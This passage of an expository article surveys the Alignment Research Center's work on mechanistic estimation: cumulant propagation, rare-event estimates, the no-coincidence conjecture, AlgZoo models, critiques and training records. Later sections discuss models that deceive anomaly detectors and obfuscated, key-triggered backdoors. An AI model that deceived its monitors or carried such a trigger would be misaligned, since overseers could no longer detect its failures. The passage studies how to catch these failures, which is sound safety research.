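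The difficult part is knowing which terms are small. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible in a wide network. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink with n, so terms that repeat a neuron must be handled more accurately. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

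With both refinements, the mean squared error falls as 1/n^K. For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues proved that the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time O(n²/ε²), the same order of time as sampling. When ε is at most of order 1/n, a version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes O(n/ε²).

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the compact versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. With K = 4, going from two layers to eight would raise this bound 256-fold. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it, according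 to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026).

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, then estimated how often the test was positive. The method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. It beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700.

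The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that even the work on random networks is incomplete, because the methods break down as depth grows. The challenge, a public contest to improve on those methods by any means, began with networks of eight hidden layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the contestant skye_nygaard (2026), describes an entry at that depth that used a fixed set of evenly arranged input points, which did not depend on the weights. Its score was 4.2 times better than the reference score for random sampling, partly because it used less than the full computing budget. Well-chosen inputs can therefore beat random sampling without any analysis of the particular network,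 so beating random sampling is not by itself evidence that a method uses the particular network's structure.

### Random formulas

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies related methods to counting problems, including random #3-SAT, the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Each clause has a factor that is 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The product of these factors is 1 if the assignment satisfies the whole formula and 0 otherwise, so its average over all assignments is the fraction that satisfy the formula.

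In the four-variable formula from the first section, each of the three clauses rules out one assignment in eight. Treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of (7/8)³, or about 67%, for the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. The true fraction is 10/16, or 62.5%. The estimate is too high because any two clauses share a variable that is plain in one and negated in the other, so no assignment can violate both.

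ARC's estimator multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the running product after each step so that it doesn't grow exponentially. Each simplification keeps the information most likely to affect the final average, given what the remaining random clauses tend to look like. The method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on random #3-SAT and on the size of the region where many random halfspaces overlap. It does less well on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. These results are compatible with the #P-hardness of exact counting because they are approximate and hold only on average over random instances.

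### The no-coincidence conjecture

Random instances need no advice because they have no special structure to describe. For trained networks, the principle requires that a short description of the relevant structure always exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes this because of a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this proposal into a precise conjecture about circuits.

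The circuits are reversible, meaning that every gate can be undone, and they map 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
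- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. Theorists conjecture that deep enough random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

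$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^{-n}\cdot 2^{2n}}=e^{-2^n}$$

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and on average 1,024 of them would produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10^(−445). Some circuits have property P because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of zeros into an ending of ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described by a short string.

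Replacing 99% with 100% in the conjecture would mean that V could never accept a circuit without property P, and the conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. The advice would be a short proof that C has the property, and deciding whether a circuit has it is coNP-complete. The hardness follows from turning a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a circuit that reads its input as three n-bit blocks x, y and z. The circuit leaves everything unchanged if x satisfies the formula and flips every bit of z if it does not. An input whose last block is all zeros keeps that ending only if x satisfies the formula, so the circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Short proofs of property P would therefore give short proofs of unsatisfiability, which would put all of coNP in NP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such proofs exist and V can check them.

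Allowing V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits makes the claim much weaker. V could accept every circuit built from a formula in this way, whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because random circuits almost never have that form. This avoids the hardness result, but V's acceptance then shows only that property P is plausible for a circuit of that kind, not that the circuit has it.

ARC's conjecture has attracted doubts. Under an additional assumption about how reductions affect typical circuits, it implies versions of itself in which V wrongly accepts only an arbitrarily small share of the random circuits that lack property P. These versions fall short of NP = coNP because V's running time may grow very quickly as that share shrinks, but they make the conjecture a bolder claim than it appears from the 99% figure. ARC also accepts that a clever sampling-based verifier might make the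 conjecture true for an uninteresting reason. In 2025 John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed wide neural networks as a baseline for studying the conjecture.

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, so nobody had refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every circuit that has property P by pure chance.

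### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information, but training can change that. Suppose ten neurons each output +1 or −1 and any nine of them behave like independent coin flips, but the product of all ten is always +1. An estimator that tracks relationships among up to four neurons would treat all ten as independent. Checking every set of ten would be impractical, because a layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10^17 such sets. Advice could solve the problem by specifying the right set.

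In late 2025 ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last layer of weights is trained. The advice lists coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them alongside ordinary training. Turning the coefficients into an estimate requires summing an infinite series, which ARC could not yet do efficiently in general.

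The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain some very small trained models, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are published in its *AlgZoo*. Models in the family it has studied most receive a sequence of random numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. ARC wants to calculate each model's accuracy from its weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
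|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Does not match sampling |

When the input is two numbers, the model's output has a few linear pieces, which ARC could check one by one. In two of the pieces, the coefficients of the two numbers should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. This difference tilts the model's decision boundary slightly and accounts for the error rate of 1 in 13,000. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with sequence length, so for the 32-parameter model ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

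In the 432-parameter model, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. Two of them track the largest number so far. These findings suggested a way of solving the task, and ARC built a larger model by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the other neurons have many strong connections, and small errors in describing each neuron add up. ARC could therefore explain a good deal about how the model works, but could not calculate how often it is right.

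Christiano (2026) confirmed in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC still could not explain the AlgZoo models and that doing so would be a huge milestone. One reader replied that they had calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but kept the code private. An accurate figure for one model would not meet ARC's challenge, because the method must also do as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over many versions of the model.

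Hilton reports experiments on trained transformers with one to four layers, in which the methods had to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Given as much computation as about 100,000 runs, the best method that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more common and then corrects for that bias. Importance sampling needs a way to find inputs that produce the event, so it may fail on the conditions that testers cannot generate.

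All this is strong evidence that explaining trained networks is difficult, but weaker evidence that it is intractable. Nobody has proved a lower bound for the AlgZoo models, and the performance of brute-force methods may not indicate what a learned explanation could achieve. Still, the largest model that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, while the largest open-weight language models have about a trillion. Other teams have moved away from seeking full explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, and attributed it largely to the need to monitor and investigate current models.

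### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he had become sceptical. One obstacle is that networks learn facts about the world as well as ways of computing. The weights may show that a language model predicts one name will follow another, but whether that prediction is accurate depends on facts outside the network. ARC's response is to start with purely computational systems, such as models that play games or solve mathematical tasks, where missing facts cannot be the reason for a failure to explain the model's behaviour.

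Matolcsi considers capacity allocation a more basic problem. An explanation has limited capacity, so the procedure that builds it needs a way to select which parts of the network's behaviour to explain and in how much detail. He argues that explaining anything interesting depends on solving this problem, and that nobody knows how. The problem could be especially serious for rare failures. A mechanism that operates on one input in a billion has almost no effect on average performance, so a procedure that searches for the best explanation of average performance is likely to leave it out.

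Matolcsi points out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) that it is unclear when a model's behaviour has been explained well enough, so ARC judges explanations by what they make possible. One use is estimating low probabilities. Another is anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason, such as the model having deceived the detector. This matters because an estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm does not account for the catastrophes it misses. According to Winer, nobody has yet stated the hope for anomaly detection as a precise mathematical conjecture.

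ARC has outlined an answer to the obstacle about real-world data. It is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, because nature has not been optimised to deceive anyone, but it wants to analyse the model mechanistically. For instance, if the inputs follow a bell curve whose centre is unknown, an estimator can use samples to locate the centre and then calculate the model's average output over the whole curve. Winer says this can be more accurate than running the model on the samples, but that ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

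### Recording structure during training

Obfuscation is a different threat because it can defeat any efficient analysis of the finished weights. ARC's approach is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

The "train and explain" form of the matching sampling principle makes this precise. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, into weights θ = T(s). For every such T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice π = E(s), taking at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator must then match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining took as long as training, it would double the total time, which ARC regards as a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

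Winer uses the game-playing program AlphaZero to illustrate what the advice might contain. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine AlphaZero's weights, so a short program can reproduce them, but it takes as long to run as the original training. ARC's best guess is that useful advice would be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. A related idea is to describe the weights as a random draw from some more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks apply again. ARC acknowledges that this doesn't work as stated, for example when a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights.

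The plan in effect denies premise 4, which says that side information does not help. Theorems about obfuscation assume that the analyst sees only the finished network, but a developer can keep a complete record of how it was made. The earlier backdoor construction, whose trigger is easy to recognise with the secret key, supports ARC on this point, but it is one artificial case. Nobody has shown that the record of an ordinary training run contains enough information, in a usable form, to estimate a large network's failures.

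The record also has to be trustworthy. A training procedure could try a million random networks and keep the one that fails most often. That network's high failure rate would be due to chance, with no underlying structure for an estimator to find. The explaining algorithm can record that the procedure selected for failure, but the estimator cannot quickly check this. Watching training therefore protects developers who control the whole process much more than it protects someone who downloads a finished model from an untrusted supplier.

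The record also cannot supply results that training never computed. If a network learns a 3-SAT formula from its data and misbehaves on inputs that satisfy it, the record may reveal the formula, but finding a satisfying assignment could still take exponential time. An estimator would presumably report a low failure rate based on the formula's general features. That estimate may be accurate enough for random inputs, but an attacker who built the formula around a known solution could still trigger the misbehavior.

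Most of the plan still lacks a worked example. The table summarises Winer's account of where each part stood in June 2026.

| Part of the plan | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match sampling | Working algorithms for some random systems, including wide networks of limited depth |
| Finding structure and turning it into advice | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| Inputs from the real world | Very little concrete work |
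| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | Very little recent work |
| Anomaly detection | No precise conjecture |

Winer says that good toy examples of turning structure into advice could be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour itself. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
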